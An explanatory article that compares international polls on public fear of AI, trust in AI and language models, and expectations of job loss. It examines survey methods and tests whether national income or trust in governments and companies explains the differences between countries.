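# Public attitudes toward large language models across countries: fear, trust and beliefs about job loss

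## How fear, trust and job-loss beliefs are surveyed

Polling companies and universities have surveyed people in dozens of countries, mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) in general and only occasionally about large language models such as ChatGPT. The answers vary widely between countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of respondents in Japan felt worried about AI and 37% felt excited. In China, 43% felt worried and more than 80% felt excited.

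Chatbots in the two countries do much the same things, so the technology cannot explain much of that gap. People may be rating AI by what they expect it to do for their country's economy or by their own experience of using it, or they may be rating the governments and companies that handle it. Part of the gap may also come from whom the survey reached and what it asked them.

### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

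A large language model ("language model" for short) is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek, that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. During training, the system repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts it after each error. It is then trained further to follow instructions.

"Artificial intelligence" covers far more than large language models, including software that filters spam, recognises faces, ranks posts and reads medical scans. Many people do not realise that things they use rely on AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 90% of respondents used social media, and 47% did not know that it relies on AI. When two people answer the same question about "AI", one may be thinking of a chatbot and the other of a robot.

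Even before ChatGPT, it was unclear what survey respondents understood by "AI". *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and deliberately left the term undefined. Respondents often described robots or computers that think for themselves, and 53% expected AI to mean more jobs lost. In a US pilot the year before, answers were similar with and without a definition. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether a definition would affect answers in Nigeria, or after ChatGPT.

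Later pollsters have mostly given respondents some explanation of AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) analyses a 25-country Pew Research Center survey. Its questionnaire describes AI in one sentence, as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", with recognising speech or pictures as the example. Neither the description nor the example suggests a chatbot. In Kenya, 49% of adults said they had heard nothing at all about AI, yet only 10% gave no answer when next asked how its growing use made them feel. At least 39% of Kenyan adults therefore reported a feeling about something they had just learned of from the interviewer.

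Gillespie and colleagues gave every respondent a definition of AI adapted from the OECD's, then a description of one of four applications, assigned at random. The share willing to trust the application was 52% for AI that doctors consult, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI that managers use in hiring and promotion. Generative AI is software that creates text, images, audio or video on request, so it is a wider category than language models.

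On average across countries, trust was almost the same whether the question concerned "AI" or "generative AI". This is the best available reason to think that polls about AI are informative about attitudes toward language models, though nobody in the experiment rated a language model by name. The study's headline figure of 46% willing to trust AI combines all four applications, and the medical one raises the average. Each country supplied only about 1,000 people, so roughly 250 per country rated generative AI.

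### Feelings, judgements, trust and forecasts

Ipsos, a market-research company, has run a yearly poll called the AI Monitor since 2022. It measures feelings by asking whether people agree that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and, separately, whether the same products excite them. It measures judgement by asking whether those products "have more benefits than drawbacks". In 2025, 52% agreed that the products made them nervous and 59% agreed that they had more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by a Stanford University institute. Those shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

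Pew's question about feelings makes people weigh one emotion against another. They can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and in the median country 42% chose the mixed answer. Gillespie and colleagues instead had people rate worry, optimism and excitement separately on a five-point scale, and counted anyone who answered "moderately" or higher as "worried". As a result, 70% of people in Japan counted as worried in that study, while only 28% told Pew a few months later that they were more concerned than excited. Both figures can be correct, but they measure different things, so they don't show that worry in Japan fell.

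Polls measure trust even less consistently, because they ask about trust in different things. Trust in answers is the belief that what a language model says is accurate. Institutional trust is the belief that governments will regulate AI well, or that companies will handle it and personal data properly. Pew asks how much people trust their own country, the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos asks about companies, using the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data".

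Gillespie and colleagues ask about trust in the AI system itself. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system, which they split into relying on its output and sharing information with it. They also ask whether people find AI trustworthy, and 58% do, while 46% are willing to trust it. They attribute the difference to risk, since people risk nothing by believing a system is reliable but might be harmed by acting on its output.

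A job-loss belief is an expectation that AI will remove jobs. People can hold it without fearing those losses, and they can fear AI for other reasons. It also matters whose jobs the question concerns. Ipsos asks respondents how likely AI is to replace their current job within five years, and whether AI will make the job market better or worse. Gillespie and colleagues asked only employees about job losses, and two in five believed that AI will replace jobs in their area. None of the questions Pew published with its 25-country report are about jobs.

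Psychologists have also written short AI questionnaires that deliberately mix these types. The five-item version used in Britain, the Arab world and China combines a personal feeling, a belief about the fate of humankind and a job-loss forecast into one "fear" score, so it measures something broader than Ipsos's "nervous" question.

The question behind any figure about jobs is worth checking in the original survey. For example, Stanford HAI's text describes answers on whether AI will create or eliminate jobs, but the chart it points to shows whether people would rather advance science through AI or protect industries through regulation. The chart's question comes from a different poll, which Ipsos (2026) carried out for Google.

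### The main cross-country polls

| Poll | Fieldwork | People and countries | How the pollsters reached them | Typical wording | Arab countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | 20 March to 3 April 2026 | 23,532 adults under 75; 32 countries | Mostly online | Agree or disagree: "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" | None |
| Pew Research Center, in Poushter and colleagues | 8 January to 26 April 2025; United States in March and June 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus US samples of 3,605 and 5,023 | By phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, online panel in Australia, online or phone in the US | How the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel" (three answers, from mainly excited to mainly concerned) | None |
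| University of Melbourne and KPMG, in Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 48,340 people; 47 countries | Online panels | "How willing are you to trust" the application described; "to what extent do you feel" worried, optimistic, excited | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Google survey, by Ipsos | 22 September to 10 October 2025 | About 21,000 adults; 21 countries | Online | Whether to put scientific advances through AI ahead of protecting industries through regulation | United Arab Emirates |

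Two of the four surveys have sponsors with a commercial interest in the subject. Google paid for its survey, and the consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the Melbourne study, although the university team ran that research independently. The largest survey is now almost two years old, and its fieldwork ended before most people outside China had heard of DeepSeek.

The four big polls all include Britain, but their coverage of the Arab world is thin. Pew's only Middle Eastern countries are Israel and Turkey, so nearly all the polls' data on Arab opinion comes from about 3,000 people in Egypt and two rich Gulf monarchies who filled in an online form. None of the four covers Algeria, Iraq, Jordan or Morocco. Coverage of China is also patchy. The Melbourne study includes it and Pew's does not, while Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied it with Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in Ipsos's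 own reports.

### Who gets into a sample

Researchers draw or weight a representative sample to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as students or people who clicked on a link. Pew and the Melbourne team both describe their samples as nationally representative but mean rather different things by the term.

Pew recruits its American panel by writing to a random selection of home addresses, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. It then weights the answers so that the mix of ages, races, education levels and party loyalties matches the population. This is about as good as modern polling gets, but after refusals and dropouts at every stage, only 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit end up in a given survey.

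The Melbourne study used commercial research panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on gender, age and region but not education, and 51% of respondents had been to university. Gillespie and colleagues report that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries and that respondents in three countries were more urban than the population. Stanford HAI notes in particular that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. The effect on results can be large. In the online study, 92% of Nigerian respondents used AI at least every few months, but 32% of the Nigerians Pew interviewed face to face, at most a few months later, had never heard of it.

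The reported contrast between richer and poorer countries remains after controlling for age and education, which gives it some support. But people who join online panels may be keener on technology than their neighbours of the same age and education, and these controls don't correct for that.

The margin of error that pollsters publish measures only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample, it is at most about 1 divided by the square root of the number of people. That gives roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, and about 6 for the 250 or so in each country who rated generative AI. Weighting widens it a little. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the 3,488 American adults it surveyed in June 2026, of whom 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Both percentages have a margin of error, so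 the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Averages and medians

Pollsters also combine results from dozens of countries into one number, and the method can change the result. Ipsos's "global" figures are averages of the national percentages, with each country counted equally. Pew reports medians, the middle value when the countries are ranked. Across 25 countries in Pew's data, the median share of adults who had heard nothing about AI was 14%, but the average was 19% because the shares in Kenya, Indonesia and India were far above the median and raised the average. For the share who are more concerned than excited, the two methods give nearly the same result, at 34% and 35%.

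Both averages count each country once, so Greece weighs as much as India and neither number represents the world's population. An average can also move without anyone changing their mind, because the list of countries has changed. Ipsos's list had 30 countries in 2025 and 32 in 2026. A rise of a point or two in the "global" share of nervous people is therefore weak evidence that people have become more nervous, until it has been checked using only the countries that took part in both years.

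## The view that richer countries are warier of AI than poorer ones

The simplest explanation for gaps as wide as the one between China and Japan is that people judge AI by what they expect to gain or lose from it. People who think it will make their country richer and their own lives easier welcome it, while those who already have secure jobs and good public services are warier because they have more to lose if AI disrupts them. If so, an Indonesian and a Canadian who know equally much about chatbots could still reasonably feel differently about them, because their countries' circumstances differ.

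Some figures fit this view very well. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*, 85% of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, as did 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia. Only 38% agreed in the United States, 37% in Germany and 34% in Canada. Similarly, 77% in China and 65% in India expected increased use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 14% in Canada. In Australia and New Zealand, more people expected AI to harm the economy than to help it.

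The University of Melbourne's 47-country study found a similar split in trust, with 57% of people in emerging economies willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies also reported using AI more, having more training in it and getting more benefits from it at work, and more of them thought existing safeguards were adequate.

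Newer polls show the same pattern. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) devotes a chapter to how widespread concern is in high-income countries. People in those countries are more worried than people in middle-income countries that AI will widen economic inequality (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026), and more likely to expect fewer jobs (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). In June, a poll by the research firm Public First found the most pessimism in advanced economies. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse (GZERO Media, 2026).

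Ipsos offers a variant of this view, in which the divide is between countries that want to guard the status quo and countries that want to change it. This differs somewhat from a claim about income, since people in a rich country may want change and people in a poor one may not. It is also harder to check, because a pollster would have to measure satisfaction with the status quo separately from views on AI, and then see whether the dissatisfied countries are keener on AI.

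### Hopes for the economy and approval of AI

The match between economic hopes and favourable opinions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two questions partly measure the same opinion. Someone who thinks AI has more benefits than drawbacks will probably count a stronger economy among the benefits.

The figures also do not show which opinion comes first. Hopes for the economy may make people favour AI, or people who like AI because they find it useful or fun may become hopeful about its economic effects. Both opinions may instead come from a general confidence in where the country is heading, which would also affect how the same respondents answered a question about high-speed trains. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) makes the related point that people's existing attitudes drive their attitudes to AI.

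The view also combines people's expectations for themselves with their expectations for their country, which can differ. Gallup, the American polling company, asked about both in 37 countries in 2026. Among adults who were aware of AI, majorities in 25 countries said it would improve their daily lives, while majorities in 18 expected it to have a positive effect on their country (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In at least seven countries, most of these adults expected to gain personally, but no majority expected the country to gain. If personal gain is what matters, national income is a rather indirect measure of it.

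### Nervousness doesn't follow income

The evidence so far has mostly been about benefits and trust, and the pattern for fear is different. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, nervousness about AI products was highest in Canada and Australia (67% each), which fits the view that richer countries are warier. But it was almost as high in India (63%), and it was lowest in two rich countries, Israel (30%) and Japan (31%). Among these five countries, income is a poor guide to nervousness.

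Six Asia-Pacific countries show what is going on. The last column is the smallest share of people who must have agreed with both statements.

| Country | Excited by AI products | Made nervous by them | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 42% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 38% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 19% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | 5% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | 3% |

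The shares of Indians and Australians who are nervous about AI differ by four points, while the shares who are excited about it differ by 43. Across all six countries, nervousness varies by 14 points and excitement by about three times as much. The keen countries in this group differ from the wary ones mostly in how many people are excited, and the keen countries are nervous too. These six countries therefore fit the claim that richer countries are less excited by AI better than the claim that they are more afraid of it.

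Singapore does not fit even that summary. It is richer per head than Australia, yet its share of excited people is 25 points higher and its answers look more like Malaysia's. Region seems to explain the answers at least as well as income does, and Ipsos describes the divide by region, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited on average and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Japan does not fit the regional pattern either, since Japanese respondents reported little of either feeling. They may avoid strong answers to any question, which would make Japan a poor test of both explanations.

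Attitudes toward AI can also change quickly within a country. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by two. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. National income changes slowly, so it could help to explain a lasting gap between Germany and China, but not swings of this size. News coverage and the arrival of chatbots in daily life are the obvious candidates for those.

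### Concern in Pew's 25 countries

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, which comes closer to measuring the overall wariness that the view is about. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited in 2025, 42% had mixed feelings, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The mixed answer was the most common in 15 of the 25 countries. "More excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any country, including the poorer ones.

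In none of the countries in Pew's data are people enthusiastic about AI overall, though they are less concerned in some than in others. People in poorer countries may expect more from AI than people in richer ones, but they mostly told Pew they had mixed feelings about it.

The top and bottom of Pew's ranking only partly fit this view. About half of adults were mainly concerned about AI in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. All but Brazil are high-income countries, though Greece and Italy are much poorer than the United States. At the other end, 16% were mainly concerned in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*. South Korea is a rich country with a large technology industry, yet a smaller share of its adults were mainly concerned than in any of the poorer countries Pew surveyed.

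India's low figure for concern may also partly reflect low awareness of AI. Pew's percentages include people who gave no answer, and in a few countries people who knew less about AI were less likely to answer. Low awareness can therefore make poorer countries look less wary, as the view predicts, even if nobody there welcomes AI for its economic promise.

In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 37% of people across the countries surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41% were equally concerned and excited, The News International reports. The share who were mainly concerned rose three points from the previous survey, but this may only be because Pew surveyed more countries.

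Gallup's results seem almost the opposite of Pew's. Chalfant reports that in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two surveys asked different questions and counted different people. At least some of Gallup's figures cover only adults who had heard of AI, and Pew found that in many countries people who know a lot about AI are more often excited about it. Excluding people who hadn't heard of AI removes far more people in Kenya than in Canada, so it may raise optimism most in the poorer countries. Even so, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) finds high levels of worry in Western countries, so Gallup and Pew roughly agree on which countries are least positive.

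### Rich countries that like AI

The contrast Melbourne Business School found between emerging and advanced economies is the best single piece of evidence that richer countries are warier of AI, because it covers 47 countries and holds after controlling for age and education. But not all emerging economies are poor. The school names six countries that show the emerging-economy pattern most strongly, and two of them, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are rich. The other four are China, India, Nigeria and Egypt.

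Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia are exceptions among advanced economies, with comparatively high trust in AI and use of it. Norway, Singapore and Switzerland are among the richest countries in the world. If having more to lose made people wary, these three should rank near the bottom on trust and use, below Greece and Portugal. Five exceptions among some thirty advanced economies don't overturn the general pattern, but most of the five are among the richer ones, which weakens that explanation.

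A defender of the view could reply that attitudes depend on growth and expectations, and that income is only a proxy for them. People in the Gulf states, Singapore and China have seen their countries transformed within a lifetime and may expect technology to transform them again. This theory is better than the one based on income, and closer to the Ipsos theory about the status quo, but it explains less about Norway and Switzerland, which were already rich two generations ago.

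Survey respondents in emerging economies may also not be typical of their countries. In the Melbourne study, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, against about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI notes that this conflicts with data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises strongly with national income per head. In Nigeria, the online sample leaned towards urban, educated people, which could explain the conflict. The view's explanation, that people are hopeful because they stand to gain from AI, may well be true of such respondents.

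### The English-speaking countries

Income also doesn't explain why people in rich English-speaking countries are more nervous about AI than people in the larger economies of the European Union, which are about as rich as Britain or New Zealand. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 67% were nervous in Canada and Australia and 65% in New Zealand, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts Britain at 62%. People in the larger EU economies are not much more enthusiastic, though. Germans are as doubtful as Americans that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and people in both Western Europe and English-speaking countries doubt that its benefits outweigh its harm to the environment.

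International polls rarely ask about particular language models, but the same group stands out when they do. Morning Consult, an American polling company, tracks "net trust" in brands, usually the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the year in nearly every market, and that net trust averaged about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia. Nearly all the distrust was in the English-speaking developed world. Trust in a brand is a loose measure, since it can reflect the company as much as its chatbot's answers, but the report suggests that the pattern in polls about "AI" carries over to language models.

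The English language can't fully explain why these countries are wary of AI, because Singapore runs its schools and government in English and most people there are excited by AI. Canadians, Australians and Britons read a lot of American news, which has been full of warnings about AI taking jobs and getting out of control. They are also used to hearing AI companies described as foreign giants, while Americans hear them described as domestic companies that are too powerful. These explanations are plausible, but the polls here don't test them. A fair test would compare, for example, English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians, who share an economy and a government but follow different media.

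The pattern is also less clear in Pew's data. Italy tied with the United States as the most concerned country in 2025, at 50%. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned, or about 40% overall. That is closer to the 25-country median of 34% than to the American figure. The English-speaking group looks most distinct when people are asked only about nervousness, without comparing it with excitement.

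### Richer people are not the warier ones

Within countries, poorer people are mostly more worried about AI than richer people, which is evidence against the idea that having more to lose makes people wary. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and education usually goes with income. In an Ipsos survey, 70% of workers in high-income households said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60% in middle-income households and 54% in low-income ones.

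These results support half of the view, since people who gain from AI do seem to like it more. The other half, that people with more to lose are warier, fails within countries. A well-paid lawyer in Toronto has more to lose than a shop assistant there but is probably less worried. The view could still hold for whole countries. For instance, people in a fast-growing economy may expect the gains to reach them, while in a slow-growing one even those who are doing well may doubt that the gains will be shared. Greater worry about inequality in rich countries would fit this. But this explanation depends on how people expect the gains to be distributed, which income per head measures poorly.

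Comparing countries by awareness of AI can also give the opposite result from comparing people within a country. People in richer countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and the Pew researcher Moira Fagan connects this with their stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs, The News International reports. Yet within many countries, excitement is more common among those who have heard a lot about AI than among those who have heard less. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little, according to Poushter and colleagues. A national average is therefore a poor guide to how wealth or knowledge affects an individual's attitude.

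### How much depends on the country at all

National averages exaggerate how much people differ between countries. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) measured this in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, using the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. Between late 2022 and early 2026, about 42,000 adults in 29 countries said how worried they were that machines, computer programmes and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. None of the questions were about language models.

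The researchers then fitted a statistical model whose only predictor was the country each person lived in. Country accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people living in the same country. Any effect of national income is part of that 5 to 7%, which also includes the effects of culture, government, news media and translation.

Even if countries account for only 6% of the variation in attitudes, the percentage of people who are worried can differ substantially between them. In the usual version of this model, differences between individuals have a fixed variance of about 3.29 (π²/3), and the country's share of the variation is v / (v + 3.29), where v is the variance between countries. A share of 6% gives a v of about 0.21, and so a standard deviation of about 0.46 on the model's scale, which is the logarithm of the odds. If 60% of people in an average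 country are worried about jobs, as in this survey, then about 70% are worried in a country one standard deviation above the average and about 49% in a country one below. Two fairly ordinary countries can therefore differ by about 20 points, so headlines about national differences are right even though most disagreement is within countries.

The actual range was wider, from 43% worried about jobs in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. Finland is far richer than the Philippines, so these two countries don't fit the view. The Philippines also had the highest concern of all 29 countries about driverless cars and robotic surgery, while people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than average with both.

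Bautista and colleagues did not test income, growth or culture as causes, and their list of countries would make a weak test of income anyway. Only India, the Philippines and South Africa are outside the high-income group, and China and Indonesia, two of the countries keenest on AI in the Ipsos poll, are missing. With more poor countries on the list, country might account for a larger share of the variation in attitudes. The long fieldwork could have exaggerated that share, because some of the apparent difference between two countries may come from interviewing people in one before most had heard of ChatGPT and in the other three years later.

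## The view that trust in governments and companies explains the differences

Norway and Singapore, both wealthy, did not fit well with the idea that rich countries are warier of AI. In both countries, at least 65% of people told Gillespie and colleagues that they had moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. In the United States, half or more lacked that confidence.

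Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, so how safe people feel may depend on whether they think someone competent is inspecting it for them. If so, people should be less nervous about AI in countries where they trust the government to regulate it and companies to handle it properly. This idea appeals to policymakers because a government can change its rules much faster than it can change national income.

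### Nervousness and trust in government

Ipsos (2025) proposed this explanation in its AI Monitor and added a question to explore it, asking whether people trusted their own government "to regulate AI responsibly". On average, 54% did. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States, at 31%. Americans were also among the most nervous people in the survey, and Ipsos wrote that their low trust "could certainly account for some of the high levels of nervousness".

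Ipsos also plotted trust against nervousness for all 30 countries but did not publish a correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is negative if one thing tends to fall as the other rises, and close to 0 if the two have no consistent relation. If the theory were right, the correlation should be clearly negative, but it is 0.04 when calculated from the percentages Ipsos published. Without Japan, the most unusual country, it is about −0.15, but with so few countries, any correlation between roughly −0.36 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

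| Country (Ipsos, 2025) | Trust the government to regulate AI | Made nervous by AI products | Excited by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | 67% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 80% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Poland | 61% | 40% | 49% |
| South Korea | 46% | 40% | 69% |
| Australia | 46% | 67% | 40% |
| Canada | 40% | 64% | 31% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 38% |

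The difference between Indonesia and the United States fits the theory. However, Japan and the United States have almost the same level of trust, yet Americans are more than twice as likely to be nervous. Japanese respondents choose "don't know" more often than most, but that doesn't explain the exception, because 51% of them said outright that they did not trust their government on AI and 54% said outright that AI products did not make them nervous.

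The five nervous English-speaking countries that Ipsos groups together (the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland and Australia) were also less trusting than average. Within the group, however, nervousness did not vary with trust. The Irish were 18 points more trusting than the Americans but equally nervous. Among the other 25 countries, trust and nervousness were positively correlated, at about 0.4, or 0.25 without Japan. Thailand, Chile, India and Singapore had high levels of both.

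Trust predicts excitement about AI products much better than it predicts fear. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government and excitement is about 0.7, and Ipsos noted that many of the most excited countries are also high-trust ones. Income also explains excitement better than fear.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew's results fit the theory better. In the 25-country survey by Poushter and colleagues, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% did not. Pew also asked about trust in three powers whose rules might matter abroad. The last column, calculated from Pew's published percentages, gives the correlation across the 25 countries between trust in each regulator and the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI.

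| Regulator | Median who trust it | Most trusting | Least trusting | Correlation with concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | India, 89% | Greece, 22% | −0.51 |
| European Union | 53% | Nigeria, 72% | Brazil, 26% | −0.27 |
| United States | 37% | Nigeria, 79% | France, 21% | −0.54 |
| China | 27% | Nigeria, 79% | Japan, 7% | −0.20 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that trust in one's own country can account for about a quarter of the variation in concern between countries, a respectable result for a single question. The correlation weakens to −0.35 without India and Greece, which are at the two ends of the trust ranking. Australia and Canada again do not fit the pattern, since about 65% trust their country but nearly half of adults are mainly concerned.

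A country can score low on Pew's measure of concern just because its people are excited. This probably explains why concern is linked to trust in Pew's data, while nervousness is not linked to trust in the Ipsos data.

The third row is odd for the theory. People's trust in the United States to regulate AI correlates with their own concern just as closely as their trust in their own country does. One possible explanation is that American companies build many of the best-known systems, so American rules protect everyone. Another is that both answers reflect a general readiness to think well of those in charge. In Nigeria, for example, only 46% trust their own country to regulate AI, well below the shares who trust the three foreign regulators, and only 24% are mainly concerned.

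There is also a problem with how trust is measured. Ipsos and Pew both asked people in the first half of 2025 about trust in their own regulator. The surveys had 21 countries in common, which should rank in much the same order if the questions measured the same thing, but the correlation between the results is only about 0.3. In Argentina, 61% trusted the government in the Ipsos poll and 33% trusted the country in Pew's. In Canada, the figures were 40% and 64%. The questions differ because Ipsos asks about the government and Pew asks about the country, and the two firms reached different sorts of people. Even so, it is hard to say that trust explains national differences in fear when two careful polls disagree about which countries are trusting.

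Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) highlights that the United States has the lowest trust in its own government on AI of any country surveyed. This is the same 31% figure from Ipsos, so it isn't independent evidence, and Japan and Hungary were within two points of it. In Pew's survey, however, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, a higher share than in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy or Japan.

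### Trust in companies

For chatbot users, the company that runs the chatbot may matter more than the government. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, an average of 47% across 32 countries agreed with a statement about companies that use AI protecting personal data. Agreement was 74% in India and 73% in China, compared with 37% in Britain, 34% in the United States, 27% in Canada and 26% in France. Ipsos describes a "significant trust deficit" behind Britain's nervousness.

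Britain, Canada and the United States seem to fit the view that low trust explains nervousness, but Japan and South Korea don't. Only 30% of people in Japan and 36% in South Korea trusted companies with their data in 2026, yet only 31% and 40% were nervous, among the lowest shares in any country polled. France is less trusting than Britain, but fewer people there were nervous in 2025 (50% against 61%). Across the 30 countries in the 2025 poll, the correlation between trust in companies and nervousness is −0.05, which is effectively zero.

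Countries differ in many ways besides trust, so changes within each country are a fairer test of the theory than comparisons between countries. Between 2024 and 2025, trust in companies fell by nine points in Hungary and nervousness rose by eleven, which fits the theory. But in India, nervousness rose by fourteen points and trust in companies rose by six. Across all 30 countries, the correlation between the two changes is about 0.2, whereas the theory predicts a negative one. Most of the changes are small enough to be sampling error, which would hide a weak relation, though probably not a strong one.

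Some of this may be due to the question, which was about personal data. Good privacy practices don't help people who fear for their jobs. Gillespie and colleagues asked more broadly about confidence in various organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. In emerging economies, 84% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64% in advanced ones. The gap for governments was much smaller, at 65% against 58%. More than 90% of people in China, Nigeria and India had confidence in the big technology companies, compared with 46% in New Zealand. If institutional trust explains why emerging economies are keener on AI, trust in companies probably matters more than trust in governments.

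### The Melbourne model of trust

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from the same study. Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a technique that fits several linked equations at once, so that one factor can affect an outcome directly and also by way of another factor. They compared four possible influences on trust in AI systems:

- Institutions: the belief that current laws and rules make AI safe, together with confidence in governments, companies, universities and health services to use it well.
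- Benefits: how far people expect good results from AI.
- Knowledge: training in AI, and how well people understand it and can use it.
- Risks: how concerned people are about possible harms.

The model estimates the strength of each influence on trust while holding the others constant. The estimates were 0.62 for institutions, 0.23 for benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and −0.08 for risks. Together, the model's predictors accounted for 79% of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for a survey of attitudes.

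The model also covers approval of AI's use in society. Trust affects approval with a strength of 0.43, and institutions also have a direct effect of 0.17. Adding the effect that runs through trust gives institutions a total effect of 0.17 + (0.62 × 0.43), or about 0.44. The same calculation for benefits gives about 0.32. Once the model includes these influences, living in an emerging economy adds almost nothing to approval (0.03 at most). The factors that make people in India or Nigeria more accepting of AI than people in Germany therefore seem to work largely through the beliefs the researchers measured.

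The model predicts trust in AI and approval of it, not fear, so this result doesn't strongly support the theory as an explanation of fear. Worry is included only as one of the four possible causes, measured as concern about risks, and it has the weakest effect. Other things being equal, people who are very concerned about the harms of AI trust it only slightly less than people who aren't. This agrees with the Ipsos data, in which trust and nervousness hardly affect each other.

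The figure of 0.62 may also overstate how much confidence in these organisations affects trust in AI, because the two measures overlap. Someone who says that hospitals, banks and technology companies will use AI in the public interest has already said something close to "I trust AI". The simple correlation between the two measures is 0.54, which avoids the modelling but not the overlap.

### Whether trust makes people calm

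Everyone in the Melbourne survey answered all the questions in one sitting, so the direction of the arrows in the model is an assumption. The researchers based it on earlier work on trust in technology, but a model with some of the arrows reversed might fit the answers about as well. For example, liking AI may lead people to assume that someone is overseeing it.

Within countries, Pew's data show that excitement about AI and trust in government to regulate it go together, but not which comes first. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned had that trust. In Indonesia, the figures were 81% and 69%. Concerned Indonesians were therefore more likely to trust their country to regulate AI than excited Greeks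 were, which suggests that much of the difference in trust between the two countries has little to do with AI.

Trust in a country's handling of AI may well depend on politics. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party trusted their country on AI more than other people did. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican did so in the spring of 2025, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Trust in foreign regulators follows a similar pattern. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Few of these people are likely to have studied American AI policy, and most were probably giving their general opinion of the United States.

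The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers only governments' own use of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people whether they were confident that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, such as lower costs, better-tailored services and fair treatment. On average, 35% were confident of none of them. People who trusted their government were more optimistic than people who didn't, but countries with high trust were not consistently more optimistic than countries with low trust. Norway was among the countries where more than 40% had low confidence, although it did well in the Melbourne study, which counted even "moderate" confidence as confidence.

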